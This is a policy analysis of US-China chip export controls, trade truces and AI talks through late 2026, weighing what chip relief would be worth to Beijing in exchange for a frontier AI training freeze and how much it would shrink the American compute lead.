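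Washington delayed the affiliates rule and kept its higher tariffs suspended, both until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. China took narrower steps, pausing the additional controls it had announced in October and suspending an older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It kept the licensing system of April 2025 in place.

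Apart from the minerals ban and some tariffs, each government gave up a measure it had created within the previous five weeks, so the truce mostly returned them to their mid-September positions. The deal was easy to reach because neither side had to give up anything it had come to depend on. A freeze would require much more of both. Negotiators also learned from the episode that a government might introduce a new control mainly to withdraw it in exchange for concessions.

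Trump said before Busan that he might discuss Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip line at the time. Afterwards he said the subject hadn't come up.

### The H200, for which China gave nothing

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. He said he had told Xi, who had responded positively, but neither government announced anything that China would do in return. The US government was to receive 25 per cent of the sales. It arranged to collect this as an import tariff when the chips passed through the United States for testing, probably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

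The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The maximum total was therefore about 750,000 chips. But in July 2026 a US trade official said very few had arrived, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

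The H200 decision is easier to read as a commercial one, made by a president who thought the sales were good for American business, than as a bargain. It may have helped to preserve the truce, but the truce was only weeks old and in no obvious danger. Anyone in Washington who later wanted to offer H200s in exchange for a freeze would be offering access that the US had already granted.

### What the 2026 summits did about AI

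Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the two leaders wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Financial News' *U.S.-China Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that China agreed to import more American farm goods and that the two governments agreed to set up a trade committee. The leaders' teams also discussed shared standards for AI safety but signed nothing. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

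By September, trade and AI were on the same agenda. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that Bessent was to spend several hours in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, discussing AI, trade and rare earths. Bessent said he was open to talks on "avoiding shared risks and avoiding bifurcation of our two systems". He expected them to cover both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Bessent and He had also handled the trade truce, so they could have exchanged concessions on trade for concessions on AI if their leaders had wanted it.

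The summit in Washington a few days later didn't produce such a trade. The governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a separate AI dialogue in November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The channel resembles the "AI red phone" that the Center for American Progress had proposed. The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027, and China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Fortune's account includes no change to the chip controls.

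Greer said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. BIS later adopted the new term in its November rule.

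The short extension left the harder trade questions, including tariffs, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions, for the next round, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com. Bessent said that China was meeting its pledge to buy 25 million tons of soybeans but was behind on $17 billion of other farm goods. US officials also said rare-earth deliveries were falling short. The two governments disagreed about whether China was delivering enough, even though these goods pass through ports and appear in trade statistics.

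Bessent described the AI dialogue more fully in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides would share practices for testing advanced models before release and tell each other about serious incidents, but they had not committed to slowing AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent warned that the two powers should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Yeshiva World's *“NO ILLUSIONS”: Bessent Unveils New U.S.-China Channel On “Superintelligence”*.

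Such exchanges could help a future freeze. Inspectors would need a shared idea of what a dangerous model is, and officials would need someone to call when they suspected a violation. But the dialogue does not limit how large a model either country may train.

### A new control days before Shenzhen

On 16 November, six days after that speech, the Commerce Department released its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the meeting, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Bessent was therefore involved in the truce, the AI dialogue and the new restriction.

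After the affiliates rule, Beijing might well have suspected that Washington had made this rule to trade away. The timing fits, but there is no sign that Trump offered to withdraw it. The Shenzhen summit produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Domestic politics is another possible explanation. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections, and Huang had briefly lost his job at Nvidia over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Both events helped those in Washington who wanted tighter controls.

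Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame divisions inside the administration. American policy does look divided. The November rule's threshold for rented compute equals about 760 H200s, yet the US government had already approved individual Chinese companies to buy 75,000, about a hundred times as many.

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two heads of state, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" the same day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

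It is hard to settle whether Washington broke a promise. It kept the suspension it had put in writing, since BIS extended the delay of the affiliates rule to 10 January. But *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing. If that was the bargain, the November rule plainly breached it, though American officials could answer that China had breached it first by delivering rare-earth magnets slowly. With no agreed text on new controls, neither government could prove its case.

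At Shenzhen the leaders did not discuss the dispute in public. The Chinese account of the meeting said the two countries would cooperate more on AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further, reporting that the leaders agreed to set up minimum guardrails and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. It mentions no limit on training or method of enforcement, so even by this account they agreed on little more than an aim.

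### Gallium, rare earths and the January deadline

China could easily have retaliated by letting its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports expire on 27 November. It had first imposed the ban in December 2024, in retaliation for an earlier round of American chip controls. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which manufacturers use in products from chips to military equipment.

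This time China held back. On 24 November its Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 10 January, the day the rest of the truce expires, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which helped meet a pledge from the May summit.

Beijing had reason to mind the rule. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027. The Straits Times' report suggests several reasons for Beijing's patience. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he may expect Trump to overrule the officials behind the restrictions. Trump had just lobbied for Huang, a leading advocate of chip sales to China,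 to return as Nvidia's chief executive. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said Beijing was waiting for the United States to decide what it wanted to do, and that action was still possible. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch".

The timing also favours waiting. Existing data centres have until 17 February to get licences, more than a month after the truce expires. Chinese negotiators can therefore ask for a softer rule in January, before the rule has cut off much of the compute their companies already rent. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, but had not done so as of 5 December. García Herrero advised Xi's team to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of the administration before the summit.

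### Whether anyone has offered chips for limits on AI

American officials do connect the controls with AI development, but only to restrict China's. The announced results of the three summits in 2026 include no chip relief in return for limits on training, though negotiators may have raised such a trade in private or in remarks that drew little attention. Chinese officials had already complained about US restrictions at the two countries' first formal AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden gave no chip relief in return, and he tightened the controls about two weeks later. Beijing will apparently accept some limits on AI without getting chips in return, though this one didn't limit what it could train.

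A more basic obstacle is that neither government has said it wants a freeze. On 8 September, Bessent objected that China wouldn't pause. Trump gave a different reason a few days later, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown, telling reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). If he meant it, he might turn down a freeze even if Xi agreed to one.

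The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave Bessent's claim some support that same week when it pushed back on the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo report. But those companies had offered no relief from chip controls, and Anthropic expected to preserve the American lead. The ministry's response is good evidence that Beijing dislikes their proposal, but much weaker evidence of how it would respond to a freeze that came with access to chips.

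The earlier trades show that Washington will give up some controls if it gets enough in return. They also show that China has things to offer other than a freeze. If Chinese officials can get chip relief by approving more exports of gallium and magnets, they have little reason to give up frontier training for it. So far, however, they have gotten only limited relief in exchange for minerals. Washington has licensed older chips and postponed a rule, but it has kept its controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, and mineral exports didn't prevent the November rule. China might get more relief in exchange for a freeze, if Washington wanted one.

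## What relief would be worth to Beijing

Beijing seems to want some kinds of relief from chip controls badly and others hardly at all. Chinese officials protest almost every new control, yet when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 and then the H200, they obstructed the sales. An American negotiator who treated the controls as a single thing could conclude from the protests that relief is worth a great deal to Beijing, or from the blocked shipments that it is worth very little.

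### The shortage Chinese developers describe

People who build AI models in China have said for years that they are short of chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 people from Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Zhipu warned that the Chinese industry was too stretched to rival the American giants, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). GDN Online reported that leading researchers also said that month that the lack of advanced chipmaking tools was holding back the sector. One of them, Tencent's chief AI scientist Yao Shunyu, still thought it very likely that a Chinese company would lead the world within three to five years.

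Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council, goes further. He writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that Chinese companies and government leaders have repeatedly called the controls the single biggest constraint on China's AI. Unlike Liang, McGuire has a reason to stress how much the controls hurt, because he wants them tightened.

The shortage has not left Chinese models far behind. A manager at Alibaba's cloud business said in June 2026 that China still lagged in computing power but was only "100 days behind" in frontier models, according to *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen 2026). Even if that is right, more chips could still be valuable to Beijing. Chinese companies have kept up partly by copying American work, but copying doesn't help them serve more users, and that would be the main use for new chips during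 a freeze.

### American chips that Beijing turned away

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it could sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September the regulator reportedly told the biggest technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. By November the government had reportedly told data centres built with state money to use only Chinese AI chips.

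The H200 got similar treatment. In January 2026 Chinese officials told companies to buy it only when necessary. Later that month they reportedly approved several hundred thousand for a few large companies, but few of the chips arrived. This looks more like rationing than a ban, because Beijing let companies ask for American chips but kept the power to refuse.

These limits fit a policy Xi Jinping has set out himself. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to concentrate on mastering advanced chips and to build AI hardware and software that China controls. That October, in its recommendations for the next five-year plan, the party called for extraordinary measures to make breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. The third phase of the state's main chip investment fund alone has 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Some local governments have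 also reportedly cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips, which need more power for the same work.

Beijing's refusal of American chips looks sincere, though it could have been a bluff to get better ones. After it snubbed the H20, Washington offered the much stronger H200 within five months. Beijing held up that chip too, for most of a year, even though this hurt its own companies. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) also treats the policy as sincere, arguing that Beijing is forgoing American chips to drive self-reliance while giving little weight to the harm this does.

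Even so, Beijing probably cares about American chips. In an interview carried by The Straits Times, Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, called the return of Jensen Huang to Nvidia "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports to China. Beijing can value access to the chips without wanting its companies to buy many of them.

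### Why Beijing might want memory and refuse processors

Importing either Nvidia H200s or high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would add computing power in China, but only the memory would help build a Chinese supplier. If Alibaba buys H200s, it gets more computing power as soon as the chips arrive, but Huawei loses the order and the experience of fixing problems for a demanding customer, and Alibaba's engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's system. If China imports HBM instead, Huawei can finish more of its own processors and sell them to Alibaba. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses eight stacks of HBM, so a million imported stacks would be enough for 125,000 processors.

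Beijing has good reason to worry about depending on US chips. Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to prolong that dependence, and buyers had known since April 2025 that Washington could suddenly cut them off.

Chinese companies see relief from the controls differently from their government. Slower chips hold back the company that has to use them, while the benefits of a domestic chip industry go mostly to other companies and to the state. Private demand for American chips is strong. The Institute for Progress forecast that smuggled chips would supply 7 per cent of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and customers would be unlikely to take the legal risks of buying smuggled chips if they didn't need them. But an American negotiator would be dealing with the government, which has already shown that it will overrule those companies.

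A freeze would probably make chipmaking tools and memory even more attractive to Beijing relative to finished American chips. In a race, turning away H200s slows China's progress at the frontier. If nobody may train a better model, that drawback mostly disappears, and Beijing can more easily wait for Chinese chips. Finished American chips would still let companies run more AI, but tools and memory would help China build up its own production during the freeze.

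### Ranking the kinds of relief

Beijing has never published a list of what it wants, so the ranking below is a judgement based on what China has reportedly asked for, how it responded to Washington's offers, and how much it spends on finding substitutes.

| Rank | Kind of relief | Evidence that Beijing wants it | What lowers its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chipmaking tools | Researchers name the lack of them as a handicap, and the state pays heavily for substitutes | New tools take years to raise output |
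| 2 | High-bandwidth memory | Beijing reportedly asked for it in 2025 | Chinese memory makers are catching up |
| 3 | Remote access | Two ministries protested when Washington restricted it | The chips stay abroad, and a freeze would limit training |
| 4 | Removing companies from US lists | Beijing gave something up for a suspension of the affiliates rule | Controls on the chips themselves still apply |
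| 5 | Finished chips such as the H200 | Chinese companies order and smuggle them | Beijing blocks or rations them |

Tools come first because they would help China make almost everything else, including memory. China's spending to replace them is the best sign of their value. In 2025, a state-backed team in Shenzhen reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. These machines print the finest features on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. The government reportedly wants working chips from the prototype by 2028. China's push for self-reliance limits its demand for simpler foreign tools, though. Beijing has reportedly told chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity, with looser terms for advanced production lines that still need foreign machines. Relief on tools that Chinese firms already make well would therefore be worth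 much less than relief on the ones they can't make.

The direct evidence of Beijing's interest is better for memory than for tools. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the HBM controls eased as part of a trade deal. This doesn't show that Beijing valued memory most, since it may have thought it couldn't get relief on tools. Memory ranks second mainly because a licence to import it should matter less once Chinese companies can make newer generations in large numbers, perhaps well before a long freeze ends. Permission for Chinese designers to use foreign foundries would probably rank close to memory, because it would also lead to more Chinese chips, but there is less evidence that Beijing has pressed for it.

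Remote access was expected to supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute. Rhodium Group estimates that firm enforcement against rented and smuggled chips, together with the withdrawal of H200 licences, would double the gap between American and Chinese firms' compute in 2027. That implies China would lose about half its supply. Renting also conflicts less with self-reliance than importing does, because rented chips stay outside China and so don't compete with Huawei's for space in Chinese data centres.

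It ranks third for two reasons. Chinese law restricts sending personal data abroad, so foreign data centres are better for training models and serving overseas customers than for serving users in China, and a freeze would forbid the largest training runs. Beijing also responded to the November rule more mildly than its words suggested. Xinhua quoted the Foreign Ministry as accusing the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", but a week later China extended its suspension of the minerals ban. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, told reporters that China's response would depend on how much American actions hurt Chinese enterprises, so Beijing may simply have been waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

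A deal on remote access might not restore what China had. In one of the two scenarios that Rhodium Group explores, Trump routes Chinese customers through the big American cloud companies. Beijing would presumably value that less than the old arrangement with data centres in Malaysia, because an American company could more easily watch what its Chinese customers were doing and cut them off.

The suspension of the affiliates rule is the clearest case of Beijing giving something up for relief, but it gave up little, because it only postponed rare-earth rules that were three weeks old. Taking a company off the Entity List would give it access to many ordinary American goods but not to advanced AI chips, which need a licence whoever buys them.

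Finished chips rank last because Beijing has twice had the chance to take them and mostly declined. This is the least certain part of the ranking, because Washington has never offered Nvidia's newest chips in large numbers, and Beijing might be willing to depend on those even though it wouldn't depend on the H20. But a freeze deal built on H200 licences would offer Beijing something it has already shown it can do without.

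### What Chinese officials have said about slowing down

Xi has spoken about losing control of AI in terms that advocates of a slowdown could welcome. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing promotes, he said countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", in the translation that the Center for American Progress quotes. Other senior officials have compared AI safety to the brakes on a car. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said a driver won't feel safe pressing the accelerator without knowing that the brakes work. MIRI, whose researchers proposed the very low training cap, cites the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Before the May 2026 summit, Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador to Washington, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US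 launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Both remarks support safety work, but both assume that AI development will continue.

Beijing's terms for discussing AI came on 30 August 2026 from Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) says the account often signals official thinking. The post set out two principles:

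1. The parties must jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".
2. Before asking China to accept rules, the United States must show that the same rules bind its own companies.

Neither principle includes a demand for chips, but the first could lead to one, because Beijing would surely argue that the export controls fall on the competition side of the line. The post also suggested joint testing, and possibly regulation, of AI capabilities that could do serious harm. This is less than a freeze, but it implies that a shared limit might sometimes make sense.

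Two weeks later Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Beijing's tone hardened. At a press briefing on 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". His published remarks amount to a rebuff, but they don't rule out a slowdown under other conditions, and they don't mention chips. The Commerce Ministry was blunter, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026).

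Chinese commentators distrusted the proposal for several reasons, only some of which concern chips. In the Chinese-language *Amodei Wants to Make the AI Frontier Slowdown a Cage for China's AI*, the nationalist columnist Hu Xijin (2026) pointed out that Amodei's essay making the proposal also asked Washington to tighten its bans on selling China chips and chipmaking tools. Hu accepted that Amodei also wanted to reduce the danger from AI. The technology analyst Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei calls for measures to slow China down while admitting that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation. Relief would remove much of what Hu and Xiang object to.

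Easing chip controls wouldn't satisfy Li Yuhua, whose commentary appeared in Huxiu's *Behind the Hidden Fight over an AI Slowdown, America Sets China Another "Hongmen Banquet"* (2026). The title, translated here from Chinese, refers to a feast at which the host's side planned to kill the guest. Li worries that a joint slowdown would rely on model tests, compute monitoring and outside verification, and that American industry standards would become the international rules for all three. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University made a similar point more calmly in May, saying China wouldn't accept compliance frameworks that the United States had defined on its own. A government with that worry would want to help write the rules, however many chips it received.

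Others doubt that American companies would slow down at all. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as saying that the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Verification could address this doubt, but it would have to cover American laboratories as thoroughly as Chinese ones.

The broadest rejection came from Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises the Chinese government on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao wants regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. His objection would apply even if China and the US were equally advanced in AI, so easing chip controls alone probably wouldn't change his mind.

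Chinese officials do worry about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called in September for more government oversight because he thought AI directly threatened the Communist Party's control, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). In the same article, the consultant Paul Triolo says that Xi wants a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". Beijing could act on either concern by supervising Chinese companies more closely, without agreeing to freeze their AI at its current level.

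### Whether Beijing has named chips as its price

No Chinese official or scholar is known to have publicly made the removal of chip controls a condition for joining a freeze. The closest precedent is a demand China reportedly made at the Geneva talks in May 2024, but that concerned whether to discuss AI safety at all.

Accounts of those talks differ on how hard China pressed for relief from the controls. McGuire says that the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about the controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the Chinese delegates as foreign policy experts "motivated to lift export controls", and says that the United States should reject any "chips for safety" deal in 2026, as it did in 2024. The magazine-style report *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* cites people familiar with the talks who say the Chinese side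 refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips. That would be a much stronger demand than the complaints McGuire describes, but none of these accounts comes from a named Chinese participant. If Beijing did set such a condition, it didn't apply it to the agreement on nuclear weapons later in 2024.

AI Safety in China collected Chinese experts' views around the May 2026 summit, and its summary doesn't list chip relief among their conditions. The experts asked for things such as reciprocity, a narrow agenda and a role for developing countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic.

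This silence is weak evidence of what Beijing would demand in a real negotiation. Nobody had offered China relief in exchange for a freeze, so its officials had no reason to say what relief they would want. Saying so in public would also be awkward, because it would mean admitting that the controls hurt while the government tells Chinese companies to manage without American chips. Since Beijing regards the controls as illegitimate, it may also expect Washington to lift them without getting a freeze in return.

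## What relief would cost the American lead

In exchange for a freeze, the United States would give up some of its lead in computing power. The usual measure of that lead is the compute gap, which is US compute divided by the compute available to Chinese firms, with chips weighted by performance. Published estimates range from about 6x to more than 100x, mainly because they count different things.

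### What Rhodium's scenarios imply

In December 2026, Rhodium Group compared an easier American policy with a stricter one, producing the estimates that bear most directly on relief. Its measure is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever the chips are. Under the easier, "transactional" policy, Chinese firms rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington shuts down rented access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

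| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production stays weak | Gap in 2030 if it grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

To estimate how much relief would shrink the American lead, suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy. China then has 100 divided by the gap, which is the ratio of American to Chinese compute.

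- If Chinese production stays weak, relief raises China's compute from 5.9 units to 20, which is 17 ÷ 5 = 3.4 times as much.
- If Chinese production grows strongly, relief raises it from 20 units to 33.3, which is 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 times as much.

Relief therefore reduces the American lead most where Beijing needs relief most. It adds roughly 13 or 14 units of compute in either case, but those units matter much more to a country that has six than to one that has 20. Rhodium rounds its ratios, so the similarity between the two increases may be partly coincidental.

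Rhodium did not model a freeze. If a freeze slowed the building of American data centres, the American stock would be smaller in 2030 and the gap might never reach 17x. The comparison also measures relief against a very strict policy. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios, with Washington too worried about Chinese retaliation to commit fully to either. Compared with that outcome, relief would shrink the American lead by a factor of less than 3.4.

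### How many chips China can make

The latest production figures point to the weak case. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly double its 2025 output, while Nvidia will sell 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. In total processing performance, Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei will therefore make less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

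Huawei needs foreign memory to make even that many. By Epoch AI's count, half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory instead of HBM. Another 430,000 use HBM that Huawei stockpiled from Samsung or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled since. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only about 240,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it has only Chinese HBM.

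The figure for 2028 comes from multiplying two gaps. Nvidia would have about 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and would get about 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte.

11 × 9 = 99

Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as China makes in 2028. Huawei would then have 11 times as much memory as before, and its output would rise from 1 per cent of Nvidia's to 11 per cent, which would still leave Nvidia making about nine times as much. Licensed HBM imports on that scale would have the same effect if Chinese factories could make enough processors to go with the memory, which they probably could. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that these factories could produce tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they used all their capacity for this.

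People have underestimated Huawei before. Epoch AI now thinks it made the 800,000 chips that the Council on Foreign Relations had generously credited it with for 2025. But that underestimate hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia. For 2026, the Council assumed Huawei would make two million chips, more than Epoch AI expects, and still estimated that their total computing power would be 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

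Rhodium's strong case would require a sharp change late in the decade. If strict enforcement left China with a fifth as much compute as the United States in 2030, most of China's compute would come from its own factories. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to keep growing through 2030, but Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's. It doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. An American negotiator who believed these forecasts would plan for relief to shrink the American lead by a factor closer to 3.4 than to 1.7.

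Beijing seems to want relief on chipmaking tools and memory most, and getting it could move China from weak chip production to strong. In Rhodium's scenarios, easing those controls while strictly enforcing the ones on finished chips and rented compute would cut the US compute lead over China from 17x to 5x. Easing only access to chips would cut it by the same amount. Easing everything would cut it to 3x, which is equivalent to 5.7 times as much Chinese compute. Much of the effect of new tools would come after 2030, though.

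### Why the other estimates differ

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October 2026, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about 9 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 per cent of total compute capacity and China 12 per cent, or 6.4 to 1. ServerNews' *China Gets Round US Sanctions Through the Cloud* (2026, in Russian) reports that the Institute for Progress puts the advantage in training compute alone at roughly 16 to 1.

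Comparisons of a single year's production show a much bigger American lead. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites American production in 2026 equal to about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. That is between 43 and 111 to 1, while Epoch AI's figures give about 26 to 1. The two sources roughly agree about American output, but Epoch's figure for Huawei is higher, at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 250,000 B300s using the chip speeds that Del Sozzo and colleagues report.

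*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world. This gap of about 14 to 1 matters for a single very large training run, but not for how much AI each country can run in total.

| Source | US advantage | What it compares |
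|---|---|---|
| RAND | 6.4 to 1 | Shares of total compute capacity |
| Rhodium Group | 7 or 12 to 1 in 2027 | Compute installed in the US and compute available to Chinese firms |
| Parrack | 9 to 1 | AI compute of the two countries |
| Cottier | 14 to 1 | One data centre in each country |
| ServerNews | 16 to 1 | Compute for training |
| Epoch AI | 26 to 1 | Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 |
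| Hudson Institute | 43 to 111 to 1 | American and Huawei production in 2026 |

The stock of compute that each side can use is a better basis than a year's output for estimating how much relief would shrink the American lead. China imports, rents and smuggles much of its compute, so its stock is far larger than Huawei's production suggests. Rhodium counts twice any chip in Virginia that Alibaba rents, as American compute because of where it is and as Chinese compute because of who uses it. If Chinese firms rented heavily inside the United States, Americans would have less compute to themselves than the ratio implies.

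The date matters as well, because China's stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented capacity. A second ChinaTalk estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, reached 2.8 million by working backwards from the AI work that Chinese companies do, but it acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. By October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated China's stock at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027.

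The forecast had 2.8 million of those 8.8 million coming from rented data centres abroad, which is the "nearly a third" that made the November rule look so severe. Chips designed in the United States, including the rented ones, made up about 65 per cent of the total. Smuggled chips made up 7 per cent.

That 7 per cent of 8.8 million is about 620,000 H100-equivalents, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled through 2025. Epoch AI's range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is a much larger share of China's compute, about a third, because the total through 2025 was less than a quarter of the 8.8 million.

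But both numbers can be right only if smuggling nearly stopped after 2025, and it doesn't seem to have. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect server shipments in public trade statistics for 2026 alone. At Epoch AI's price of roughly $40,000 for a B300, that would buy about 275,000 B300s, or nearly a million H100-equivalents. The true number must be lower, because the money also paid for the rest of each server and some of the servers were ordinary ones. Even so, the 7 per cent forecast is probably too low, and the real compute gap is probably a bit smaller than in estimates that rely on it.

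These counts also allow a rough price for two kinds of relief that Washington could grant quickly:

- **Rented compute.** If the November rule cut off all 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents, China would have 6 million in 2027. Restoring them would give it 47 per cent more.
- **The H200.** Washington has approved Chinese purchases of up to about 750,000. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if every one arrived, they would add at most 12.5 per cent to the same 6 million. The forecast may already include some of them.

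Undoing the November rule would reduce the American lead by almost four times as much as letting in every H200 the United States has already approved.

### The cost while the freeze holds

During a freeze, Chinese companies would mostly use extra chips to run the models they already had. RAND points out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. The rest lets a country use AI widely, support several leading companies and sell AI services abroad, and with relief China could do more of all three.

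Most of the civilian benefit to China wouldn't harm the United States. A Chinese hospital could use AI to read more scans without reducing the number American hospitals read. American cloud companies would lose some foreign customers to Chinese competitors, and Washington would lose some of the influence that comes with supplying other countries' AI, but these are real yet ordinary commercial losses.

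Military use is more worrying because the ratio of the two sides' compute matters there. Parrack argues that with nine times the compute, the United States could put several AI defenders against every AI attacker China fields and still outnumber China everywhere else. With five times the compute, it could put three defenders against each attacker and have some left over, but with three times, it would have none left.

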